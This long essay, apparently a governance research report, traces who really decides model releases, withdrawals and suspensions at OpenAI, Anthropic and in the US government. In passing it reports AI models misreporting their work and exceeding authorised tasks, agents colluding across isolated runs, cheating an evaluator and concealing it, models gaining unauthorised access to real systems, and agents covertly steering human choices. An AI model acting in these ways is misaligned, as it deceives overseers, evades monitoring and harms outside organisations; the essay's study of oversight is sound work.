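Access to Astra involved two decisions. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Axios, 2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the most powerful cybersecurity functions. This is how OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) could describe Astra on launch day as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed" while news reports described a limited release. The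 person who approved the broad release may not have chosen the testers.

The committee's part is harder to establish. Unlike OpenAI's disclosures about o1, *Path to Astra* doesn't mention a review by the committee, although Astra had reached a higher risk level than any earlier OpenAI model. The committee may still have reviewed the model. The next document to check is the system card, the technical safety report that OpenAI promised to publish at launch. Until a document or a committee member confirms a review, outsiders can record only that the committee had the power to halt the release and that the release went ahead.

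### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, calls the decision a rare case of a large developer abandoning a release over safety.

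Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Journal. Jain said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go beyond the task they had authorised, sometimes by trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. It had improved in other respects, including being less likely to give up on tasks too early, and Jain described this as a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

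Jain explained the decision but didn't claim to have made it, and the reports attribute it to "the company". Altman might have delegated the decision to Jain, acted on a recommendation from Jain's team to withdraw, or decided himself and left Jain to explain. A dated recommendation from the safety team would help distinguish these possibilities, particularly if Altman was still preparing for the launch when he received it. OpenAI's annual developer conference was on 29 September, the day after the announcement, and old drafts of the programme might show how late the decision was made.

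The framework may not have governed this decision, because misleading a user about finished work doesn't fall under any of its three risk categories. But in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats staying within authorised limits as one of the safeguards for a model with Critical cyber capabilities. If GPT-6.1 Astra had those capabilities too, its tendency to exceed its limits could have meant its safeguards were inadequate. Otherwise, Jain may have been applying a quality standard for which no published rule names a decision-maker.

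The withdrawal also applied only to public release. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users, according to a statement to CNBC quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI could therefore still use GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and it would be wrong to record the decision as a halt to internal deployment. OpenAI had introduced two other models the week before and said more would follow soon, so withholding this one probably set the company back less than the headlines implied.

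The reports here draw mainly on what Jain and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal and CNBC, so they amount to one company's account, however many outlets repeat it. Someone at OpenAI did stop a planned launch, and most safety frameworks have no comparable example. But the answer is incomplete by the standard Rosenbacke and colleagues set, because the person who owned the decision is not named.

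### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and both were offline three days later. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

A US government order caused the suspension, as both Anthropic and the government confirm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received the directive at 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". His under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, also answered questions about the letter before a House committee. The controls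 lasted 18 days, and users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not literally require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

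#### Who had a choice

Until the letter arrived, Anthropic decided whether to withdraw the model. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, puts the effort at about 24 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and refused to explain the threat.

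Phone records could show which account of the morning is right. In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to take the models down before ordering it to, and Anthropic left them up. Amodei did much of the talking, but neither account shows whether he decided alone to keep them up or consulted the board.

Officials had even more discretion. Mayer Brown describes the order as unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had not counted remote access to software as an export. No existing rule forced Lutnick to act, and few people had to agree with him. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that letters of this kind don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

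But Lutnick may not have made the decision himself. An unnamed US official told Axios that Lutnick had acted at Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The official also said that when Amodei realised the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is right, Trump held the real authority behind Lutnick's formal authority, and they wanted Anthropic to shut the models down for all users. The account comes from a single official, who had an interest in making the administration look decisive.

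The government's formal authority was in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, said in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn it. Anthropic still complied within five hours, stopping two models that evening. It faced the threat of criminal and civil penalties, and no company would want to learn in court that it had misjudged the law. The letter's legal basis was much weaker than that of OpenAI's directors in November 2023, who had a clear right to remove Sam Altman but could not make their decision last a week.

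#### Who started it

Amazon may have played a smaller part than it first appears. Its researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day. Herrera and Nolan call this the trigger for the crackdown.

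At least five other companies contacted senior officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had also upset officials by giving more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also points to worries about China.

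In Dahl's terms, Jassy's M depends on how likely the order would have been without his call. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The call could still have prompted officials to make that evaluation when they did. The best evidence would be internal emails from 10 and 11 June, which would show whether anyone had already drafted the letter.

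#### Who let the models return

The government also controlled the return. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. In his letter, which Axios obtained for *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick refers to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they could test them before release.

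Accounts still conflict on how good the safeguards were. A US official told Axios that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's early changes as inadequate. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also found that several weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. CAISI's test results would show whether the agency required a real improvement or just wanted a reason to end the dispute.

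Records from before the launch would also be useful. Anthropic claimed that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier said only that Anthropic notified the government several times and that the government did not object. Explicit approval would mean that officials took part in ratifying the launch, whereas they might have failed to object because nobody with authority had read the notices.

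#### The government's role in later releases

The order also affected companies that had not received one. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. This was almost certainly OpenAI, which was holding back GPT-5.6 at the time and talking with officials daily. One administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Yet Trump's 2 June executive order set up only a voluntary process, in which developers could share a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal", which suggests how a voluntary process might still bind them.

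The government should therefore be counted among those who could have blocked Astra's release. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention any official clearance, but OpenAI had good reason to check in advance whether Lutnick would object. If the company did check, the government could have influenced the release without issuing an order that outsiders can find.

Officials have since claimed authority over how companies respond to incidents too. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, Trump's Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Trump had endorsed voluntary oversight only weeks earlier. The declaration applies after something goes wrong, so it isn't evidence of a new veto over releases.

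### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The change affected who could later insist on a pause and on what grounds.

Under version 2.2, which was in force until version 3.0 replaced it, the board ratified amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could only advise. The board should therefore have approved version 3.0 in the same way, but the changelog gives only the date. To confirm that it did, a researcher would need minutes, a resolution or a statement from someone who took part. The trust's influence is particularly hard to judge, because "consulting" could mean weeks of argument or an email the day before. Anthropic would have followed its own procedure even if the trustees had objected and the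 directors had gone ahead. The researcher would also need to know who the directors and trustees were in February. Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, for example, had not yet become trustees.

The rewrite that removed the pledge to pause also gave the trust a right of approval over some decisions. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the new policy requires both the board and the trust to approve a decision to go ahead when it rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, for instance from competitors' similar models. Version 2.2 had entitled the trust only to advance notice.

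It should become easier to find out whether the trustees have used that right. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to produce Risk Reports explaining why it continues to develop and deploy its models, and it provides for external review. If a report relies on marginal risk, the researcher should ask when the trustees approved it, what they had read, and whether they asked for changes.

The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more versions by 8 July. Version 3.3, dated 26 May, was the latest when Anthropic launched Fable, and version 3.4 followed a week after Fable's return. Version 3.3 is therefore the one to use in reconstructing the launch, and comparing it with version 3.4 could show whether the dispute with the government changed who decides.

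### The four decisions by step

In the table, "rule" marks an entry that comes only from a written procedure.

| Decision | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Rule: Altman or a delegate. OpenAI writes "we" | OpenAI, opening access in stages | Rule: Safety and Security Committee. Review unconfirmed |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown, after internal tests | Rule, if the framework applied: Altman or a delegate. Jain spoke for the company | OpenAI, by cancelling the October launch | Rule: Safety and Security Committee. Part unknown |
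| Suspension of Fable 5 | Amazon, other companies and reportedly the National Security Agency | Lutnick, by signed letter; reportedly at Trump's direction | Anthropic, by disabling the model for everyone | CAISI and the National Security Agency, according to an official |
| Rewrite of Anthropic's policy | Unknown | Rule: the board, after consulting the trust. Vote unconfirmed | Anthropic | Rule: external reviewers of Risk Reports |

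On this evidence, an outsider can confirm the formally named decision-maker in one of the four cases, the suspension of Fable, where that person was a government official. An outsider can't do so for any of the three decisions that the companies made themselves. The difference probably reflects paperwork more than who obeyed the rules. A company can announce a release without publishing anyone's signature, but Lutnick had to sign a letter for it to have legal force, and a congressional committee could question his under secretary about it.

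The "unknown" entries under initiation may matter as much as the missing signatures, because whoever first proposed withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra, or dropping Anthropic's pledge, could have had more influence than the people who approved the decision.

### Decisions that never came up

These cases are public because they were unusual, and they involve only two companies, so one in four is not an estimate of how often outsiders can confirm decision-makers in general. A crisis also tends to bring in chief executives and cabinet members, who might have nothing to do with an ordinary launch. If OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company expected it, the model might not appear here. A researcher could reduce this bias by listing every model a company released in a year, choosing several at random and reconstructing those decisions too. The sample might include launches such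 as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which attracted much less attention than Astra.

Bachrach and Baratz objected that people keep some matters from ever coming to a decision, and random sampling still wouldn't reach those matters. In 1962 they imagined a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing there. He may fear seeming disloyal, expect to be alone, or assume that his proposal will fail. The minutes would show no conflict, and a researcher who relied on them would conclude that nobody had used power over the professor.

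Non-decisions are hard to identify because anything that didn't happen could count as one. If OpenAI's board never discussed closing the company, that doesn't show that someone suppressed the idea. The researcher needs evidence that a particular person had a particular proposal or warning, and can then test it in five steps.

1. **Find the proposal or warning.** It could be in a message, an incident ticket, a draft agenda or a resignation letter. It needs a date and an author who was in a position to know.
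2. **Identify who was entitled to act on it,** using the rules in force on that date.
3. **Check whether it reached them.** Agendas, minutes and lists of documents received are better evidence than a member's memory.
4. **If it didn't, find where it stopped and why.** Someone may have blocked it, or failed to see its importance. The author may also have held it back, expecting a refusal. Only blocking and expected refusal are signs of power.
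5. **Compare it with similar matters that did get through.** If warnings about lost revenue reach the chief executive in a day and warnings about safety take a month, chance is a less likely explanation.

The unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May passes the first step, but the available accounts suggest that they didn't understand its significance. The researcher should record this as a failure to recognise a problem rather than a use of power, unless a document shows that someone told the engineers to drop it.

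The National Security Agency's reported push for export controls is a better candidate. In early June, officials had not adopted the proposal. If Amazon's researchers had found nothing, officials might never have adopted it, and a study of government decisions about AI would have missed both the proposal and whoever was resisting it. Someone at Anthropic received Amazon's warning before the government acted, and it is also worth tracing whether that warning reached the board's safety and risk committee before Lutnick's letter did.

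A researcher could also apply the test to Anthropic's old pledge. Before February 2026, an employee who thought the company lacked adequate safeguards could cite a written promise to pause. The researcher could ask former staff whether anyone did, and how far up the company the argument went. If several people cited the promise but no case reached the board, the directors who later approved the rewritten pledge may never have heard the arguments for acting on the promise.

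Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record that would make some of this easier. It would name anyone who challenged a decision beforehand and anyone who overrode a serious warning. They want a supervisor to keep the challengers' names confidential so junior staff can object safely. They also point out that an objection recorded after the decision shows only that somebody listened to it.

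People who expect a refusal may not write down their warnings or proposals, so the absence of a suppressed proposal from even a good record is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Interviews are the main way to learn about these cases. The researcher can ask former employees what they decided not to raise, when, and whose refusal they expected.

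## Where positional analysis fails in fast-moving technical firms

Positional analysis would have missed OpenAI's staff in 2023, whose threat to leave helped bring back the chief executive, and it would miss a compute supplier that has no votes. It can also fail when the officer with formal authority approves a decision but knows too little to judge it. She may have started the job last month, or nobody may have told her about a problem that should have made her refuse. Outsiders can often spot these failures and correct for them.

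### When the approver knows less than the specialist

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out how someone can hold the right to decide and still leave most decisions to a subordinate. In their model, a superior chooses one project from several, or none. A specialist investigates the projects for her. They all look alike at first, and some would be so harmful that neither person would choose blindly. With probability E, the superior learns what every project is worth. With probability e, the specialist does. There are three possible results:

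- **The superior is informed.** She picks the project she likes best, whatever the specialist advises. The probability is E.
- **Only the specialist is informed.** He proposes the project he likes best and she accepts it, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. The probability is (1 − E) × e.
- **Neither is informed.** Nothing happens. The probability is (1 − E) × (1 − e).

Suppose a training run has become unstable and there are several ways to rescue it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the chief executive has E = 0.2 and the head of training has e = 0.8. The chief executive really decides in 20% of such cases. The head of training decides in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and in the remaining 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% the company does nothing.

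The company's records would show the chief executive approving a plan in 84% of cases. An analyst using positional analysis would attribute all of these decisions to her, even though she had no means of judging the choice she accepted in about three-quarters of them.

She could investigate more, but this may discourage the specialist, who in the model puts more effort into finding the answer when he expects to get his way. If she raises E to 0.5 and his e falls to 0.5 as a result, she decides half the cases and he decides a quarter, so the company acts in 75% of them instead of 84%. A superior can therefore have good reasons to limit how much she investigates. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-designed organisation in their model gives superiors more to supervise than they can comfortably handle, because this reassures subordinates that their work won't be wasted.

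#### When their interests differ

All this assumes that the specialist's interests are close enough to the superior's for her to accept his proposal. In the basic model, his favourite project never harms her, so accepting always makes sense. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the projects would cause her a loss.

Suppose a good rescue plan gains the company 10 and a bad one loses it 30. An uninformed chief executive should accept a proposal only if she thinks it is more than 75% likely to be good. If she trusts the head of training enough to put the chance at 90%, she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 and accepts. If she suspects that he prefers the plan that would make the most interesting research paper, she might put the chance at 60%, in which case she expects to lose 6 and refuses. His share of the decisions then falls from 64% to zero, and the company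 does nothing in 80% of cases.

A subordinate can regain some influence over his superior's decision by presenting evidence. She can refuse to approve any project until he has ruled out the harmful one, and then accept his choice among the others. She still doesn't know which project is best, but her formal right to refuse has protected her from the worst. The safety case that Google DeepMind requires could protect its governance body in the same way.

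Different interests also affect what the specialist tells his superior beforehand. Let β be the fraction of his ideal outcome he can expect when she makes the choice herself. Aghion and Tirole show that he benefits from helping her investigate only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.8, he must expect more than 80% of what he wants. The best-informed specialists therefore have the most reason to keep quiet, unless they trust their superior to choose much as they would.

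#### What an outsider can look for

Nobody outside the company can measure E or e, but some of the conditions that lower E are visible, such as a tight deadline or a superior with many teams to supervise. In the model, the less time a superior has, the more likely she is to approve a proposal after only a brief check. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who don't get involved until the annual report, when they have little choice but to approve it. For an AI release, the researcher should find out how many days the approver had between receiving the test results and the planned launch.

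Aghion and Tirole also suggest ways to measure real authority but don't test them. A researcher could use questionnaires, look at who benefits from decisions, count how often superiors overrule subordinates, or find out whose favour people in the organisation seek. The count of overrulings would need correcting, because specialists don't propose what they expect to be refused. Former staff of an AI company could say whom a team leader would talk to before formally asking for chips, and whether the approver ever sent a plan back with a change the specialist hadn't suggested. Such a change would be hard to make without understanding the plan.

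The model simplifies by assuming that executives know everything or nothing, when they usually know something in between. It isn't based on data, so it can't show how often specialists actually make the decisions. It is useful to an outsider because it explains why a long record of approvals is weak evidence of control.

### When the chart is out of date

A researcher can also get the wrong answer simply because someone has changed jobs. Company announcements and press reports document these changes in research, safety and compute posts between 2024 and 2026:

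| Company | Post | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief scientist | Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, May 2024 |
| OpenAI | Head of alignment research | Jan Leike to John Schulman, May 2024; Schulman left in August 2024 |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry moved to other work, July 2024; OpenAI was advertising the post in December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Chief technology officer | Mira Murati resigned, September 2024 |
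| OpenAI | Head of research | Bob McGrew to Mark Chen, September 2024 |
| OpenAI | Head of compute and data centres | Sachin Katti to Uday Ruddarraju, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Chief technology officer | Sam McCandlish to Rahul Patil, October 2025 |
| Google | Chief AI architect | New post for Koray Kavukcuoglu, June 2025 |
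| Google | Chief technologist for AI infrastructure | New post for Amin Vahdat, December 2025 |

The list is incomplete, and we can't calculate a turnover rate from it because it omits posts that didn't change hands. But it shows how quickly an account of one decision can become outdated as a description of the company. Murati, McGrew, Sutskever and Leike were the central figures in the dispute over the Superalignment team's chips. By the end of September 2024, all four had left OpenAI or announced their departure.

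If a fraction r of posts changes hands each year, a chart of N posts that is t years old will contain roughly this many wrong names:

wrong names = N × [1 − (1 − r)ᵗ]

If 30% of a firm's 20 posts change hands each year, its organization chart will have about three wrong names after six months, six after a year and about ten after two years.

Most findings depend on several names at once, so even three errors in 20 can undermine them. Each name on the six-month-old chart has about an 84% chance of still being right. A researcher who uses the chart to identify one person for each of the four steps in a decision has about a 50% chance (0.84⁴) of getting all four right.

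This assumes that people leave independently of one another, but often they don't. Murati and McGrew announced their departures on the same day as Barret Zoph, another research executive. A chart drawn up the day before would have been less accurate than a chart several months old that was drawn up after the reorganisation. The number of reorganisations since a chart was drawn up is therefore a more useful check than its age in months.

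Someone's work can also change while the organization chart remains accurate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives McCandlish's title as chief architect, which suggests he designs models. But in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he introduces himself as a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. A researcher looking for the people who influence safety decisions could easily have left him out.

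Mismatches like this are signs that the chart may be out of date, as are interim titles and advertisements for posts it shows as filled. The best remedy is a list with one row for each period in which someone held a post, giving the start and end dates and their sources. If the evidence doesn't cover the day of the decision, the researcher should leave the name blank rather than assume that the last known holder was still in the post.

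New appointments can affect real authority too. Aghion and Tirole point out that superiors get better at supervising with experience, and that rapid hiring overloads them. A new head of compute may therefore start with a low E (the probability of being informed about the options) and rely on long-serving deputies. For decisions made in the first few months after an appointment, it makes sense to interview the deputies as well.

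### When the choice happens below the chart

Many choices that shape a release, such as which test environments to use and which incidents count as minor, never reach anyone senior. OpenAI's agent incident of May to July 2026 is the best-documented example of how such choices can leave senior officers with nothing to act on.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers had noticed some of the traffic in May, two months before an audit revealed what it meant.

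Someone below the senior officers did act. OpenAI deleted the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had relied on. Once the evaluations resumed, the agents needed only a few days to set up another board. Restarting the evaluations was one of the most important decisions in the episode, though it may have looked like a routine repair. The account doesn't identify who made that decision or mention anyone who approved it.

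A formal right to stop work has an effect only if someone notices a problem, someone judges it to be serious, the warning reaches a person who holds that right, and that person acts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the problem has a 20% chance of being judged serious and each of the other steps has a 90% chance of happening. The chance that the work stops is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15%. If the person with the right to stop the work were certain to act, it would rise only to 16%. If staff could recognise a serious problem 60% of the time, it would rise to 44%. Whoever writes the rule on what counts as serious may therefore have more influence than whoever holds the veto.

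OpenAI responded much faster to a later incident. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, recounts the company's own description of it. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. By then the company knew what to look for, so this isn't a fair comparison with May. The two and a half hours are relevant to a study of authority because the reviewer may have needed them to understand what had happened, or may have spent them looking for someone with the right to stop the run.

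A long delay between the discovery of a problem and the first report to a senior officer suggests that someone too junior to appear on the organization chart was making the decisions. So does an incident that the company first described as minor and later as serious. To find out who was responsible, the researcher should ask for the severity rules in force on that date and ask who wrote and applied them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest separately timing the delays from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the fix.

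The rules for sorting alerts matter even when nobody makes a mistake. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. Other automated checks reduce these to about 50 of the highest priority, or one in 2,000, for people to review. The people who set the priorities therefore have much control over what everyone above them hears about. Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised this as power over the agenda, but the people who hold it may be engineers who are not named in any safety framework.

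### When the evaluator works for someone else

Some of these choices happen outside the company. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's evaluation environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' working systems.

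Neither Anthropic's organisation chart nor the contractor's would show both the people who set up that environment and Anthropic's own staff. To find out who could have prevented the incidents, a researcher would need to know who configured the network, who at Anthropic checked it, and whether the contractor could stop a test without asking. If each company thought the other was checking, nobody may have controlled that step.

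Anthropic also has power over outside assessors, because it decides what they see and publish. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic still redacted METR's report of 5 November 2026, and Scripps News reports that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but defended them because he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

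The scope of an assessment can matter as much as the redactions. According to Mint, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. METR had planned to verify how much compute went to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway through the assessment, so the 6% remains the company's own figure. Whoever agreed to drop the check influenced what outsiders can know about compute, and it would be worth asking both organisations who that was.

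References to third-party environments, acknowledgements of outside testers and blacked-out passages suggest that a chart of the company's own staff is incomplete. The contract or agreed scope of work is the document to request, because it should show who chose the tests, who could halt them, who saw the results first and who could remove material from the report.

### When the specialist is an AI agent

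At a frontier AI company, the specialist who makes a proposal may now be an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research and development to such agents a "handoff". They separate doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They divide decision-making into direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorization, which means approving consequential steps such as a costly training run or a release.

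According to the report, companies have handed decision-making to agents less than any other part of the work. People still set the broad direction, and go/no-go decisions are made by senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and Responsible Scaling Officers, or by safety and security committees. The report's executive summary, however, suggests that companies increasingly hand deployment decisions to agents. It bases this on Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, but that figure doesn't show that agents are being given deployment decisions.

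Anthropic used a six-level scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint. The share of work at this level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic did not find Claude working fully autonomously in any area it measured.

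The word "leads" has misled readers. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts it in quotation marks, but Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, changes it to "drives". A task would still count as one that Claude led if a person set the goal, supervised the work and approved the result, so neither word means that Claude chose the company's research priorities or approved 26% of its decisions.

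The measurement has weaknesses too. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged that its own models did the rating. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The new figure may still be right, but outsiders haven't been able to check it. An average can also miss the most important cases. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people could remain involved in most work while agents led every task in one line of research.

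According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an outside assessment by METR in November found that human researchers remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

#### A signature without a judgement

A rule that a person must approve each release ensures that someone signs off, but that person may just be accepting a choice an AI agent made. Aghion and Tirole's model also applies to this case, with the AI agent as the specialist. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if the true number is much lower, their managers have far more work to check, so E,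 the probability that a manager knows enough to judge the options independently, falls.

Managers are also under pressure to check the AI's work quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. A manager who skips or hurries an approval saves some of that time.

In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Dahl's measure of influence, M, subtracts how often they would have chosen it without the agent. The agent's influence was only 0.06 if they would have chosen it 80% of the time anyway, and 0.36 if they would have chosen it half the time.

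The model's main assumption also fails, without anyone noticing, when an agent is misaligned. A chief executive who distrusted the head of training would ask for evidence, but she has less reason to ask for it from an agent that has often been right, even if its aims have started to differ from hers.

An approver who can't explain why one option was better than the others is probably relying on the agent. Approvals that arrive faster than anyone could have read the material are another sign of this. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of decisions that only people may make, and test approvers by mixing flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many they reject. Apollo Research carries out related tests on companies' automated monitors, so it has an interest in this idea, but the idea is good. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain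 decisions but hasn't specified which.

Without such tests, the researcher can trace an agent's power back to the people who wrote its instructions, set its compute budget and decided what it could do without approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for the standing instructions that agents carry out, since an agent can keep following them long after that person has changed jobs. The record of a decision should list the agent as the source of the proposal and that person as the one who delegated the work.

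Outsiders may not know which models a company is using internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged a large gap in public information about how companies organise internal deployment. METR's assessment filled a little of this gap by revealing that Anthropic had completed three training runs between July and October 2026 for models it had not released. Each involved a decision to start training and probably another to use the model internally. A researcher who began with a list of public releases would have missed all of these decisions.

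### When the chart is right

Executives can still block decisions they lack the expertise to make, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that specialists run AI companies and executives sign what they receive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can always overrule the specialist, whose authority lasts only while the superior has no reason to do so. The superior also needs less knowledge to refuse than to choose. A chief executive who can't tell which of four training methods is best can still decline to release the result.

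Control over budgets gives executives similar power. OpenAI's executives turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips, even though the team knew the most about the work.

Companies can also replace specialists. OpenAI kept training frontier models after Sutskever, Murati and McGrew left, which suggests that none of them was indispensable. The staff's threat to resign in 2023 gave them leverage because nearly everyone joined it. An individual engineer who threatens to resign over a training run has much less, unless only two or three other people understand the system and they would leave too.

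A superior who rarely intervenes may still be powerful. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who deliberately let small matters go so that subordinates will keep taking the initiative, and step in only when the stakes are high. Counting every decision equally would make such a person look like a figurehead, so it is better to look separately at the few decisions that could have harmed the company most.

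The chart is probably most accurate where one person has both the votes and the top job, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to expect such owners to pay attention. When several people share the profits, each may leave the checking to the others. This doesn't always hold, since more owners can also mean more people checking.

Anthropic's seven founders share their voting control, and some of them are also the specialists in charge of compute and safety, so the model's E and e sometimes belong to the same person. Formal positions may therefore be a better guide to real authority at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where the directors have the highest formal authority but mostly work elsewhere. This overlap also weakens the separation Fama and Jensen recommended, because a founder who understands a training run well enough to check it may also be running it.

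How accurately an organization chart shows who is in control also depends on the decision. An executive is more likely to control a ten-year compute contract than the choice of a test environment, which someone may make without telling her. Halting a training run falls in between, because a decision becomes harder to reverse once work has begun. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who can intervene only after work has started will do so only if the expected loss from letting it continue is greater than the loss from stopping it. An executive who would have refused a run on its first day may therefore let it continue in its sixth week, even though she has the same formal right to halt it. The researcher needs to know when she first heard of the problem and how much would have been lost by stopping then.

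## Combining the evidence into a finding

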